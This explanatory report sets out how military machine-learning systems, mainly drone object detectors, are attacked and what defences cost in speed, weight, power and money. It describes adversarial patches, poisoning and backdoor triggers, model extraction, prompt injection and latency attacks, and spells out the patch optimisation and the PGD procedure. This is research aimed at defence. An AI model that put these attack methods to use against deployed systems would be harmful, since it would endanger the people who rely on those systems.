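# Security against performance in military AI: what hardening costs in speed, size and efficiency

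## Attacks on military machine learning and the hardware it runs on

Military machine learning uses computer models that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, American systems are mainly narrow tools that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, and drones still need a good deal of piloting. These models have weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. A printed pattern on its roof can hide a truck from a model, and doctored training pictures can plant a fault that stays inactive until an attacker triggers it. Hardening is any change to a model, its software or its hardware meant to make such attacks fail or harder to carry out. It reduces accuracy or adds to the time, memory, power, weight or money a system needs, and a small drone has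 little margin for any of these.

### Hiding a car from a drone

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tried to hide cars from a detector that works on aerial images. The researchers worked at two Australian universities and used civilian cars, but a drone searching for a military vehicle can run the same kind of software.

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1 that it contains an object. Running a trained model on an input to get an output is called inference. The software then discards every box that scores below a threshold, which was 0.5 in this experiment. To hide a car, the attacker therefore only has to lower its score below 0.5, not to zero.

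The team trained a widely used detector, YOLOv3, on overhead images of cars. They then trained the pattern without changing the detector. Starting from random pixels, they pasted the pattern onto the cars in several hundred photographs of the chosen place, ran the detector, and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to lower the highest score in each picture. Two extra terms in the calculation kept the colours printable and the pattern smooth. The team also made random changes to size, angle and brightness to simulate imprecise printing, imprecise placement and changing light.

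An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern placed in a scene to mislead a model that views it through a camera. In one test, researchers printed a patch at A0 size (1189 by 841 mm), laid it on car roofs, and filmed from a drone at 60 metres and from a tenth-floor balcony at 40 metres. A second design used three long strips on the ground around the car, and in one case the model's score for the car fell from 0.914 to 0.288. Across cars, designs and lighting, the patches cut the average score by between a quarter and four fifths.

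Those numbers have to be read alongside the threat model, the statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Here the attacker wanted to hide cars in one known place, knew everything about the detector, and could put printed paper in the scene but could not touch the aircraft or its software. Full knowledge of the detector makes this a white-box attack, whereas a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. An enemy could plausibly gain white-box access, because Du and colleagues point out that a detector may come from open-source code and that an attacker who gets hold of one can reverse-engineer it. Both points apply to armed forces that lose drones over enemy ground. The rest of the set-up is less representative of military use, where a detector may work in infrared, at longer range, on vehicles under nets. According to DARPA's *SABER*, a US defence research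 programme for testing battlefield AI, nobody has practically demonstrated attacks of this kind in operational settings.

### The main attacks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes the standard American taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It sorts attacks by whether they damage the integrity of the model's answers, the model's availability, or the privacy of the model and its training data.

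Most of the research concerns integrity, and most of that concerns the adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. In its usual form the attacker looks for

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{x'\,:\,\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),\, y\big)$$

where *x* is the original input, *y* the right answer, *f* the model, and *L* the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. Training pushes the loss down; the attacker pushes it up. The budget *ε* limits how far the altered input may sit from the original. For images it is often the largest change allowed in any one pixel, small enough that a person notices nothing. A white-box attacker calculates which way to nudge each pixel to raise the loss, takes a small step, trims the result back inside the budget, and repeats. A black-box attacker has to estimate that direction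 from many queries, or build the attack against a similar model and hope that it transfers.

An attacker using a patch can change the pixels as much as the printer permits, but only inside a small area, and the same pattern has to work from many heights and angles. Having to work across so many conditions makes the attack much weaker. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured this effect on 24 simulated drone images, using a model that labels each pixel by what it belongs to. A pattern fitted to a single image made the model stop labelling 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the pattern as vehicle, compared with 6.5% for a pattern that had to work for every vehicle, height and placement.

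Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when an attacker inserts or changes some of the training examples to make the model worse in general or to make it fail on chosen targets. In a backdoor attack, which is a type of poisoning, the doctored examples carry a mark, called a trigger, and the finished model behaves normally until the same mark appears in the field. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, judges it intractable to test a model against every possible trigger. It also warns that tampering with open datasets can be hard to detect, even where a military adds its own mission data.

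Model theft, or model extraction, means working out a model's design or behaviour from its answers. With enough queries, an attacker can train a passable copy. The European Defence Agency's risk guideline *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) classes extraction as an "oracle attack", along with attempts to reconstruct the training data. A stolen copy also makes other attacks easier, because the attacker can prepare adversarial examples against it without time pressure. In war, an attacker can also take a model more directly, by recovering a drone from the field and reading its memory.

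Language models receive their instructions and the material they work on in one stream of text, and cannot reliably distinguish the two. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker exploits this by typing malicious instructions directly or hiding them in a web page or captured report that the model will later process. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection as a threat to integrity, availability and privacy, and also as a means of misuse, in which a user gets around the model's safeguards.

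Energy-latency attacks increase the time and battery power a system uses rather than changing its answer. An attacker with only black-box access can do this by supplying an input that takes unusually long to process, such as an image full of false objects for a detector to sort through, or a question that produces a very long reply.

The National Academies committee found that conventional threats to software and networks often outweigh attacks specific to machine learning, and it calls strong cyber defence the first line of protection for the model too. But cyber defence can't stop someone from physically changing what a sensor sees, for example by painting a roof.

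### Measuring an attack

Three figures recur in the literature. Clean accuracy is how often a model is right on inputs nobody has tampered with. Robust accuracy is how often it is right under a stated attack. Attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of video frames, in which the attack achieves its aim. Researchers often count only the inputs that the model got right beforehand, since the attacker gains nothing by spoiling the others. On that convention, if the aim is any wrong answer and the attack never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the three fit together:

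$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate})$$

A hypothetical detector is right on 95% of clean images, and an attack succeeds on 40% of those, which leaves a robust accuracy of 57%. A second is right on only 70% of clean images, but the attack succeeds on just 20% of those, which leaves 56%. The attack succeeds half as often against the second detector, but the two have nearly equal robust accuracy, and the second is much less accurate when nobody attacks. A report that gives only one of these figures can make either detector look like the better choice.

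Robust accuracy and attack success rates also apply only to the attack and conditions tested. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, one patch had an overall success rate of about 13% against one model, but it succeeded in 69% of near-vertical views from 19 to 30 metres up and in under 4% from 50 to 63 metres.

A patch may do some of its damage just by covering part of the car, whatever its pattern. Careful experiments therefore include a control, an unoptimised patch of the same size. Shrestha and colleagues tested such controls on four object detectors and found that they accounted for between half and nine tenths of the raw success rate. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, pasted roof patches into street images and measured the detector's average precision, which combines how many vehicles it finds with how many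 of its detections are correct. Average precision was 56% on clean images, 20% with a patch of random colours and 6% with an optimised patch. Woo and Lee attribute the fall mainly to the optimised pattern, but that is hard to accept for the roof patch, since random colours alone accounted for 36 of the 50 points lost.

A drop in confidence is even weaker evidence. One car in the Australian test kept an average of 75% of its original confidence score with the patch. A car that starts at 0.9 would then average about 0.67, well above the threshold, and the detector would still report it in most frames.

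Speed is measured as latency, the time one input takes from start to finish, and throughput, the number of inputs the system handles per second. A processor that works through images in large batches may have high throughput but also high latency, because each image waits its turn. The Australian team filmed at 25 frames per second. At that rate, a detector that handles frames one at a time has 40 milliseconds for each. Detection and any defence that runs during inference must both fit within that time, or the system starts skipping frames.

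### The computers

The largest models run in data centres on graphics processing units (GPUs), which do thousands of multiplications at once. NVIDIA specifies 40,000 of its Rubin GPUs and 12 petabytes of fast memory for a 100-megawatt site. That comes to about 300 gigabytes and 2.5 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the power used by the rest of the site. Each liquid-cooled rack holds 72 GPUs and weighs well over a tonne.

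An edge device is a computer carried on a drone, vehicle, satellite or soldier. The more capable ones contain an embedded GPU module, a small board with a GPU, ordinary processors and memory. The distributor OpenZeka lists NVIDIA's Jetson T5000 as having 128 gigabytes of memory, a power draw of 40 to 130 watts and a board measuring 100 by 87 mm. A module of this class weighs a few hundred grams with its cooling plate. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, identifies the Jetson family as the most widely fielded edge chips, used in China and Russia as well.

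The next tier down is field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits an engineer can reconfigure after manufacture. A circuit designed for one model can run it quickly on little power, but changing the model requires new engineering work. AMD's Kria K26 module has 4 gigabytes of memory, draws on the order of ten watts and weighs tens of grams. The lowest tier is the microcontroller, a complete small computer on one chip. STMicroelectronics' STM32H743 has one megabyte of working memory, runs on less than a watt and weighs about a gram.

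YOLOv3, the detector from the car experiment, has about 62 million parameters, the numbers set during training. At four bytes each, they take up roughly 250 megabytes. The FPGA module and the Jetson can easily hold that, but the microcontroller would need 250 times as much memory as it has, even without a defence.

Engineers refer to the physical limits on onboard hardware as SWaP, short for size, weight and power. These are hard to trade separately because a faster chip draws more power and produces more heat, so the aircraft has to carry a bigger battery and a metal plate or fan for cooling. As a result, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chips designed for use on board perform orders of magnitude fewer calculations than the processors behind the best models.

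An aircraft can send pictures by radio to a data centre that does the heavy computing, but an enemy can jam or exploit that link, and even a good link adds delay while the target moves. GovAI expects armed forces to run the most capable models on outside computers and smaller ones on the aircraft. Much current equipment already works alone. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian firms build autonomy as a separate module, a compact chip with its software and sometimes a camera, that fits many kinds of drone. The blogger elmerdata's *Blitzkrieg*, which summarises a New York Times report of August 24, 2026, describes a small Russian drone with no radio antennas. Operators had sent it towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, and investigators concluded that it selected its own target there. It hit a wall and killed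 three people. Such a drone cannot use outside computers, so any defence for its model has to run on board.

### Families of hardening

No single defence covers all these attacks. The EDA guideline recommends combining several, but warns that defences may degrade a model's performance and efficiency. Some types of defence incur this loss once, before the system is deployed, while others incur it on every input.

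| Family | How it works | What it mainly consumes |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attacked inputs made during the training itself | Computing time in training; clean accuracy |
| Screening of training data | Traces where examples came from and removes suspect ones | Staff time and money before deployment |
| Input purification | Processes each input to remove or weaken an attack before the model runs | Time per input; some clean accuracy |
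| Attack detection with fallback | Flags suspect inputs and switches to simpler software | Time per input; capability lost to false alarms |
| Ensembles | Run several models on the same input and combine their outputs | Memory and power |
| Certified defences | Give a mathematical guarantee against every attack of a stated kind and size, often by running the model many times | Time and energy per input; clean accuracy |
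| Trusted execution environments | Keep the model in a protected area of a chip that the rest of the machine cannot read | Memory and time; choice of chips |
| Filters on language models | Check what goes into the model and what comes out | Time per request; legitimate requests refused |

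## How delay, weight and power draw reduce mission performance

Hardening adds delay and weight and uses power and money, but a military unit notices only that its drones fly more slowly, land sooner or are fewer in number. These operational losses are not proportional to the technical burden. A defence that makes a detector ten times slower may barely slow a drone, while 50 grams of extra equipment can cut its speed by a quarter.

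### Reaction time and safe speed

A drone flying among trees or buildings has to be able to stop within the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. Call this sensing distance *d*, the drone's deceleration *a*, and its reaction time *T*. The reaction time runs from the moment the obstacle comes into range to the moment the motors start to brake, so it includes the detector and any defence that runs with it. At speed *v* the drone covers a distance *vT* before it begins to slow down, and another *v*²/2*a* while braking. At the highest safe speed, these two distances add up to exactly *d*:

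$$vT + \frac{v^2}{2a} = d$$

Solving the quadratic for *v* gives

$$v = a\left(\sqrt{T^2 + \frac{2d}{a}} - T\right)$$

The following speeds are for a drone that brakes at 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity.

| Reaction time | Safe speed with 20 m sensing distance | Safe speed with 5 m sensing distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 14.0 m/s | 7.0 m/s |
| 0.2 s | 13.2 m/s | 6.1 m/s |
| 1.4 s | 8.8 m/s | 2.9 m/s |

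With 20 metres of sensing distance, a tenfold increase in delay from 0.02 to 0.2 seconds reduces the drone's speed by only 6%. Increasing the delay to 1.4 seconds reduces it by a further third. The drone needs about 2.8 seconds to brake from 14 m/s, and a delay has little effect until it is a sizeable fraction of that time. With 5 metres of sensing distance, braking takes half as long, so the same tenfold increase reduces speed by 12%.

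A shorter sensing distance can reduce safe speed more than a longer delay does. If the drone with the 0.2-second delay detects obstacles at 15 metres instead of 20, its safe speed drops from 13.2 to 11.3 m/s, more than twice the loss from the tenfold increase in delay. A defence that blurs or shrinks images could therefore reduce safe speed more by shortening *d* than by increasing *T*. Limited computing power also shortens *d*, because it forces engineers to use smaller images. In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) fed their onboard model images only 224 pixels across, and they name this as the main limit on detecting distant pedestrians.

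The result is similar for a drone that dodges instead of stopping. Moving sideways by a distance *R* and coming to rest again takes 2√(*R*/*a*), which is about 0.45 seconds for half a metre at 10 m/s². *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs* (2026) allows 0.015 seconds for detection and control together, so at short range a faster computer would help very little. The paper's main argument for radar is that it keeps its range in poor visibility.

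When a drone attacks a moving vehicle, any delay lets the vehicle move farther from where the drone last located it. A truck at 15 m/s moves 3 metres in 0.2 seconds and 21 metres in 1.4 seconds. Software can predict where the truck will be, but a longer delay gives the driver more time to brake or turn.

Engineers also use a simpler rule that a drone flying below 30 km/h needs a detector that processes at least 20 frames per second. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) cites this threshold for a detector that ran at 24.3 frames per second on a Jetson Orin Nano, one of NVIDIA's smaller embedded modules, and at 65.4 on the larger AGX Orin. Each frame took 41 milliseconds on the smaller module, so a defence could add only 9 milliseconds before the detector fell below 20 frames per second. The safe-speed formula does not justify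 a sharp limit, because a drone with 20 metres of sensing distance loses about a quarter of a metre per second of safe speed when the delay rises from 50 to 100 milliseconds.

### When the computer is the bottleneck

*Roofline Model for UAVs* (Krishnan, Wan and colleagues, 2022) presents a design tool for unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs) built on the same formula. The tool, called the F-1 model, plots a drone's safe speed against the number of decisions it makes per second. Safe speed rises with the decision rate at first, then levels off at a "roof" set by the drone's thrust, weight and sensing distance. The decision rate at which it levels off is called the knee-point. A faster computer raises the drone's safe speed only below the knee-point.

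For the AscTec Pelican, a research quadcopter, the knee-point was 43 decisions per second. A conventional program that first maps the surroundings and then plans a route made only 1.1 decisions per second on the Pelican's onboard computer, which limited the aircraft to 2.3 m/s. DroNet, a small neural network that turns images directly into steering commands, made 178 per second on the same computer. Under this model, a defence that made DroNet four times slower would barely affect the Pelican's speed, whereas any slowdown of the mapping program would reduce it.

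Very small drones may have no such margin. Krishnan and colleagues also modelled a nano-drone, a palm-sized aircraft, with a chip designed to run DroNet on 64 milliwatts. The chip made 6 decisions per second, but the aircraft could have used 26.

The team checked the model by flying four quadcopters towards an obstacle 3 metres away at increasing speeds, with five attempts at each speed. The model overestimated the safe speeds by 5.1% to 9.5%. These flights tested little besides the braking physics, because the test program had the obstacle's position in advance and ran no vision model.

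The F-1 model can also miss the delay that a defence adds. It sets the reaction time equal to the time of the slowest stage, because it assumes that the camera, computer and controller all work at once on successive frames, as on an assembly line. But each frame still has to pass through every stage. Suppose an engineer adds a defence that takes 30 milliseconds per frame and runs on its own processor, in addition to a detector that also takes 30. The number of decisions per second stays the same, so the model shows no loss of performance, but each decision arrives 30 milliseconds later. When *T* is used to judge a defence, it has to be the full time from camera to motor.

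### Weight and heat

Extra weight lowers the safe speed by reducing *a*, because a heavier drone has less thrust to spare for braking. The test quadcopters' motors could lift only about 1,740 grams, and the lightest version already weighed 1,620. In the model, adding 50 grams cut the safe speed from 2.13 to 1.58 m/s, or by 26% (the paper reports 35%, which does not match its own speeds). Another 50 grams cut it only to 1.53 m/s. The speed lost per gram therefore varies, and an engineer has to calculate it for each aircraft.

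Cooling adds weight too. Krishnan and colleagues estimate that the heat sink, a finned block of metal, weighs 162 grams for a 30-watt computer and 81 grams for a 15-watt one. They compared two computers on a DJI Spark, a small consumer drone. NVIDIA's AGX weighs 280 grams without its heat sink and ran DroNet at 230 frames per second, while Intel's Neural Compute Stick weighs 47 grams and ran it at 150. The modelled drone could fly faster with the slower computer. If the AGX's power draw could be halved without slowing it down, the drone's safe speed would rise by 75%. A Spark carrying an AGX is impractical, because the drone weighs only about 300 grams, and the gain would be much smaller on a larger drone.

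The same study modelled a Pelican with a second onboard computer to check the first, and its safe speed fell by a third. Some defences that run several models at once would also need a second computer.

Newer modules do more for their weight, but they come in fixed sizes. *VLA-AN* (2025) rules out the Jetson Thor, the family that includes the T5000, as too heavy for most drones. It uses the smaller Orin NX, which added about 80 grams in a stripped-down installation. Cai and colleagues put the same module at about 180 grams with its carrier board. They had tried the 8-gigabyte Orin Nano, but their programs did not all fit in its memory, so they had to move from a 15-watt module to a 25-watt one. A defence that needs slightly more memory than a module has can also force a move to one that draws more power.

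### Flight time

*A 64mW DNN-based Visual Navigation Engine for Autonomous Nano-Drones* (2018) reports how much an onboard computer shortens the flight of a 27-gram drone. The drone carried a 5-gram board with a camera and the chip that runs DroNet, a neural network for navigation, and hovered half a metre above the ground until its battery ran out. It flew for about 440 seconds without the board, 350 seconds with the board attached but switched off, and 340 seconds with the board running. The board's weight therefore cut flight time by about 90 seconds, and its power draw cut it by about 10 more.

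Basic rotor theory predicts much the same. The power needed to hover rises roughly with weight to the power of 3/2, so on the same battery the flight time *t* changes with the mass *m* as

$$\frac{t_2}{t_1} = \left(\frac{m_1}{m_2}\right)^{3/2}$$

For 27 and 32 grams, this gives 341 seconds, close to the 350 measured. By the same rule, the weight of a 180-gram computer cuts a 2-kilogram drone's flight time by about 12%, even when the computer is off.

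On a large drone, the computer's power draw also reduces flight time only slightly. *ReS2tAC* (2021) compares the power draw of a Jetson AGX Xavier at its highest power setting with that of the DJI Matrice 210, which uses about 635 watts in flight. The computer accounted for some 3% of the total, or at most one minute of a 33-minute flight, not counting the effect of its weight. *Is the edge really necessary for drone computing offloading?* (2024) reaches a similar result for an earlier version of the aircraft, and finds that moving the computing to the ground would extend its range only slightly.

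Delay can reduce a drone's range more than power draw does. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* (2019) found that its test drone used nearly the same power at 5 and at 10 m/s, because most of the energy goes into staying in the air. A drone that flies slower because of delay therefore covers less ground on the same battery. In 20 minutes, the drone in the worked example covers 15.8 kilometres at 13.2 m/s but only 10.6 kilometres at 8.8 m/s.

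Running the computer at lower power does not always save energy. *Pagoda* (2025) ran a language model on a Jetson AGX Orin at two settings. At full speed, the module drew 62.2 watts and took 1.9 seconds to process a batch of 32 inputs. At a very low setting, it drew 15.6 watts and took 16.7 seconds. Multiplying power by time gives about 119 joules per batch at the high setting and 260 at the low one, so the low setting used more than twice as much energy. However, the module produces heat more slowly at the low setting, so it can use a smaller heat sink.

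### Fewer drones for the same budget

Armed forces buy small attack drones in bulk to a target price, so a more expensive computer means fewer drones. If hardening adds *h* to a drone's price *c*, a budget *B* buys *B*/(*c* + *h*) drones instead of *B*/*c*, and the fraction lost is *h*/(*c* + *h*).

The first phase of the US Drone Dominance Program calls for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each, for a total of $150 million, according to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*. If hardening required a more powerful computer that added $500 to each drone, the same money would buy about 27,300 drones, 9% fewer. The War Department's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* says the programme aims to bring the price down to about $3,000 as orders grow to 150,000 per phase. At that price, the same computer would reduce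 the number of drones bought by 14%, or more than 21,000. If the cost of hardening stays fixed while drones get cheaper, it takes a growing share of the budget, and hardening has to save a larger share of the drones bought to be worth the money.

The margin is even smaller in Ukraine. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes vision modules that cost roughly $70 and keep a small attack drone on its target after the radio link fails. The maker says one brigade using its products raised its hit rate from 20% to 80%, but the figure is preliminary and the maker has a commercial interest in it. A defence that doubled the module's price would add only about $70 to the drone, but one that needed a Jetson would make the drone much more expensive.

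### Computing on board or by radio

A drone can avoid most of these limits by sending its images to a computer on the ground, which can be as heavy and use as much power as needed. Whether this is also faster depends on the data link.

*Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (Azimi, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) timed a small vision-language model, which answers written questions about an image, on a Jetson module and on a server. It also tested splitting the work, so that the Jetson turned the image into a compact numerical form and the server wrote the answer. The tests replayed a recording of a civilian 4G connection for the link between the two.

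| Where the model ran | Weak link (average 2.1 Mbit/s) | Medium link (43.5 Mbit/s) | Strong link (65 Mbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the drone's computer | 2.77 s | 2.73 s | 2.73 s |
| On the server | 3.87 s | 0.83 s | 0.77 s |
| Split between them | 3.59 s | 2.19 s | 2.17 s |

The server took about 0.7 seconds to compute an answer, but uploading the image over the weak link took 3.2 seconds. From these figures, the server becomes faster at a little over 3 megabits per second. Splitting the work was never the fastest option, but it cut the Jetson's energy use per question from 26 to 15 joules.

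Many field radios are far below that crossover. Cai and colleagues had about 0.1 megabits per second, so a single small image took 8 seconds to send, and the round trip took roughly 10 seconds including the server's delay. They got an answer in about 0.8 seconds by running two small models on board, one to describe the scene in words and another to reason about the description. Single models that processed the image directly took 2.8 to 7.6 seconds on the same module.

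Even 0.8 seconds is too long for a control loop, so the team kept the language model out of it. The model ran once for each type of object, to determine such things as whether it moves and how much room to leave around it, and the software stored the results. Obstacle detection kept running at 10 frames per second. Engineers could also run a slow defence outside the loop if its result stays valid for a while, but a check that has to inspect every frame must stay inside.

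None of these tests involved an enemy jamming the link. Despite that risk, GovAI expects advanced autonomy to arrive first through outside computers and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, while cheap mass-produced drones get more limited software. If current hardware limits and trends in model efficiency hold, GovAI estimates that models as capable as today's best will take at least one to three years to fit on most drones. That estimate covers only whether the drone can carry the model, and the most capable models are also still too slow for many fast-paced drone tasks.

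A ground station could run checks that no small drone could run on board, but jamming the link would also cut off those checks. The Kyiv Independent points out that autonomy is most useful when the connection fails.

### Latency attacks

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that use up a system's time or battery, and finds one mechanism behind most of them. Some stage of the software takes longer when it receives more items, and the attacker finds an input that produces far more items than usual.

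Object detectors are the standard example. A detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object, and many detectors then compare the boxes in pairs to remove duplicates. A hundred boxes make 4,950 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, so an attacker who makes the detector propose ten times as many boxes may cause about a hundred times as many comparisons. The final list of objects can still be correct, so a monitor that checks only accuracy may miss the attack.

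Some newer detectors have no such comparison step and take the same time on every image. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) showed that the attack then works on the next stage, the tracker, which is the software that follows each object from frame to frame. A tracker compares every new detection with every object it already follows. False detections add to this work immediately. If they persist, the tracker starts following them too, which adds more work in later frames.

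The team tested this on a Jetson AGX Orin, using driving videos and a deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and added the same precomputed pattern to every frame. When the pattern changed each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, detection and tracking with a common tracker took 1.09 to 1.47 times as long, depending on the detector, and no frame missed its deadline. When the limit was 32 levels, the worst slowdown was 13.5 times, and every frame was late.

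Systems that pass each detection on to further models can slow down much more. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) attacked several such civilian systems in *AESOP*. In a traffic monitor, each car the detector found went on to a second model that read its number plate, so false cars created a lot of extra work. The time per frame rose from 45 milliseconds to 13.6 seconds. In a wildlife camera, the energy per image rose from 0.04 to 1,720 joules. These basic systems used untrained models, so the figures are better evidence of how much delay and energy use can grow than of what would happen in service. The team also built a more realistic traffic monitor with common safeguards. Limiting the queue between models kept that system running under attack, but only by discarding 96.7% of the detections.

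In both studies, the attacker could alter the whole image digitally, which an enemy on the ground normally cannot do. Researchers have also slowed driving systems by physical means, including projected light, but there is much less evidence for these attacks. Armed forces can also put out many cheap decoys, a cruder method that gives the tracker real objects to follow and requires no knowledge of the model.

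The threat to the battery depends on the equipment. An energy attack on a large drone can at most hold the computer at full power, which would shorten the flight by no more than a minute, based on the Matrice figures. An unattended ground sensor that has to last for weeks on one battery is much more vulnerable, because its computer normally does very little.

### Spare computing time as a protection

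Whether a slowdown does any harm depends largely on how much time the system had to spare. Suppose the software normally takes a time *t*, a defence adds a fixed time *h*, and each frame has a deadline *D*. The largest slowdown *k* of the original software that still meets the deadline is

$$k = \frac{D - h}{t}$$

If a system has a deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame and its software takes 15, the software can slow down by a factor of 2.2 before frames are late. Adding a defence against adversarial patches that takes 12 milliseconds raises the total to 27, so every frame is still on time in ordinary tests. But the original software can now slow down by a factor of only 1.4. The weaker tracker attack, which slows it by a factor of 1.47, would raise the total to 34 milliseconds and make the system miss a deadline it would have met without the defence. Defences that run several models on each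 input use up this margin fastest.

One tracker in the *TrackFlood* experiments has an extra stage that corrects for the camera's own movement. This stage takes a long time, regardless of the number of detections. The tracker missed deadlines even under weak attacks in which simpler trackers met theirs, though its relative slowdown was smaller than theirs.

The obvious remedy is to cap the number of detections the tracker accepts per frame. When Gu and colleagues tested a cap, it largely restored normal speed but also discarded a significant number of genuine detections when there was no attack. The cap also has to come before the computationally intensive step. According to the survey, many systems limit only the number of results a stage passes on, after it has already done the work.

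Some efficiency measures also reduce the margin. A model that stops early on easy inputs has a low average running time, and an engineer who chooses a computer to match that average leaves no spare capacity for an attacker's hard inputs. *Roofline Model for UAVs* advises exchanging computing power above the knee-point for a lighter, cooler computer, which creates a similar problem. The study found that one module on the DJI Spark ran DroNet six times faster than the aircraft could use. In peacetime that excess adds weight without improving performance, but under a latency attack the software could become six times slower before the drone had to slow down.

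## Adversarial training and its cost in accuracy and model size

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, adds no step at inference. A hardened model does the same number of calculations per image as an ordinary model of the same design, so it uses none of the spare computing time that protects a drone against latency attacks. Its drawbacks in the field are more mistakes on unaltered images and the larger networks that engineers choose to recover some of the lost accuracy.

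Adversarial training can make a classifier much more robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary classifier had a clean accuracy of 93.8% and a robust accuracy of zero. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy to 43.5% but lowered clean accuracy to 83.5%.

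### The training procedure

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, written *θ*, to lower the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training lowers the average loss after an attacker has done its worst to each example. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, write the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\right]$$

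The inner part finds the change *δ*, within the budget *ε*, that raises the loss most, which is the attack from the first section. The outer part trains the model by choosing the parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual settings for CIFAR-10, shown below.

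1. Add a small random change to every pixel, of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255.
2. Run the model on the altered image and calculate the loss. This is a forward pass.
3. Work back through the network to find, for each pixel, whether a higher or lower value would raise the loss. This is a backward pass.
4. Move every pixel 2 levels in the direction that raises the loss.
5. If a pixel is now more than 8 levels from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
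6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been ten rounds, then update the model's parameters using the attacked image and its correct label.

In symbols, each round replaces *δ* with

$$\text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

where *α* is the step of 2 levels and "clip" is the projection. Every update changes the model, so the next batch of images needs fresh attacks against the new version.

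### Training time

An ordinary update takes one forward and one backward pass. An adversarial update with ten attack steps takes eleven of each, or about eleven times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues arrive at a multiple of nine, counting each of their updates as equivalent to 27 forward passes and an ordinary update as 3. Their attack steps take less computation than full updates because the backward pass computes gradients only for the pixels, not the parameters, but their loss also compares the model's answers on clean and attacked images, which adds some computation.

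A force that trains a model once and uses it for years can ignore the extra training time. It matters much more if the enemy keeps changing its vehicles, camouflage or decoys. Suppose a detector takes 10 hours to retrain in the ordinary way. Adversarial training would take 90 to 110 hours on the same computers, so a unit that wanted a new version every week would spend more than half the week waiting for it. The unit could rent more GPUs instead, at roughly ten times the price of ordinary retraining for each version.

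Meyers's doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), finds that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, meaning the work grows in proportion to the size of the problem, and concludes that this gives them a computing advantage over defenders. An attacker may need only one pattern that works, while the defender generates attacks on every training image many times.

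Training for longer can also cause robust overfitting, a sharp drop in robust accuracy late in training. According to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026), stopping early and averaging the parameters over time partly prevent it. To know when to stop, engineers have to keep measuring robust accuracy during training, and each measurement requires another round of attacks.

### A timing study of adversarial fine-tuning

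*Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026), a civilian study, measured how much time each part of the process takes. It started with detectors that already contained a backdoor and tried to remove it by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on a small set of examples. The defender had a few hundred clean images and did not know the trigger. For each image, the software chose one object and used 30 attack steps to find a change that made the detector misclassify or miss that object. The detector then trained on both the clean and the attacked version of the image.

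On one H100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, generating the attacks took between 85% and 99% of the time per batch.

| Detector | Time per batch of 8 images | Share spent generating attacks |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 1.35–2.14 s | 88.4–94.9% |
| FCOS | 2.27–2.76 s | 93.5–99.5% |
| DINO | 4.11–6.15 s | 85.9–92.5% |

Counting passes gives about the same result, since 30 of the 32 passes (94%) are attack steps and the other two are training passes. The ranges in the table come from different versions of the method. Attacking only objects that the detector already recognised clearly made some versions more than a third faster, because matching predictions to the object then took less time.

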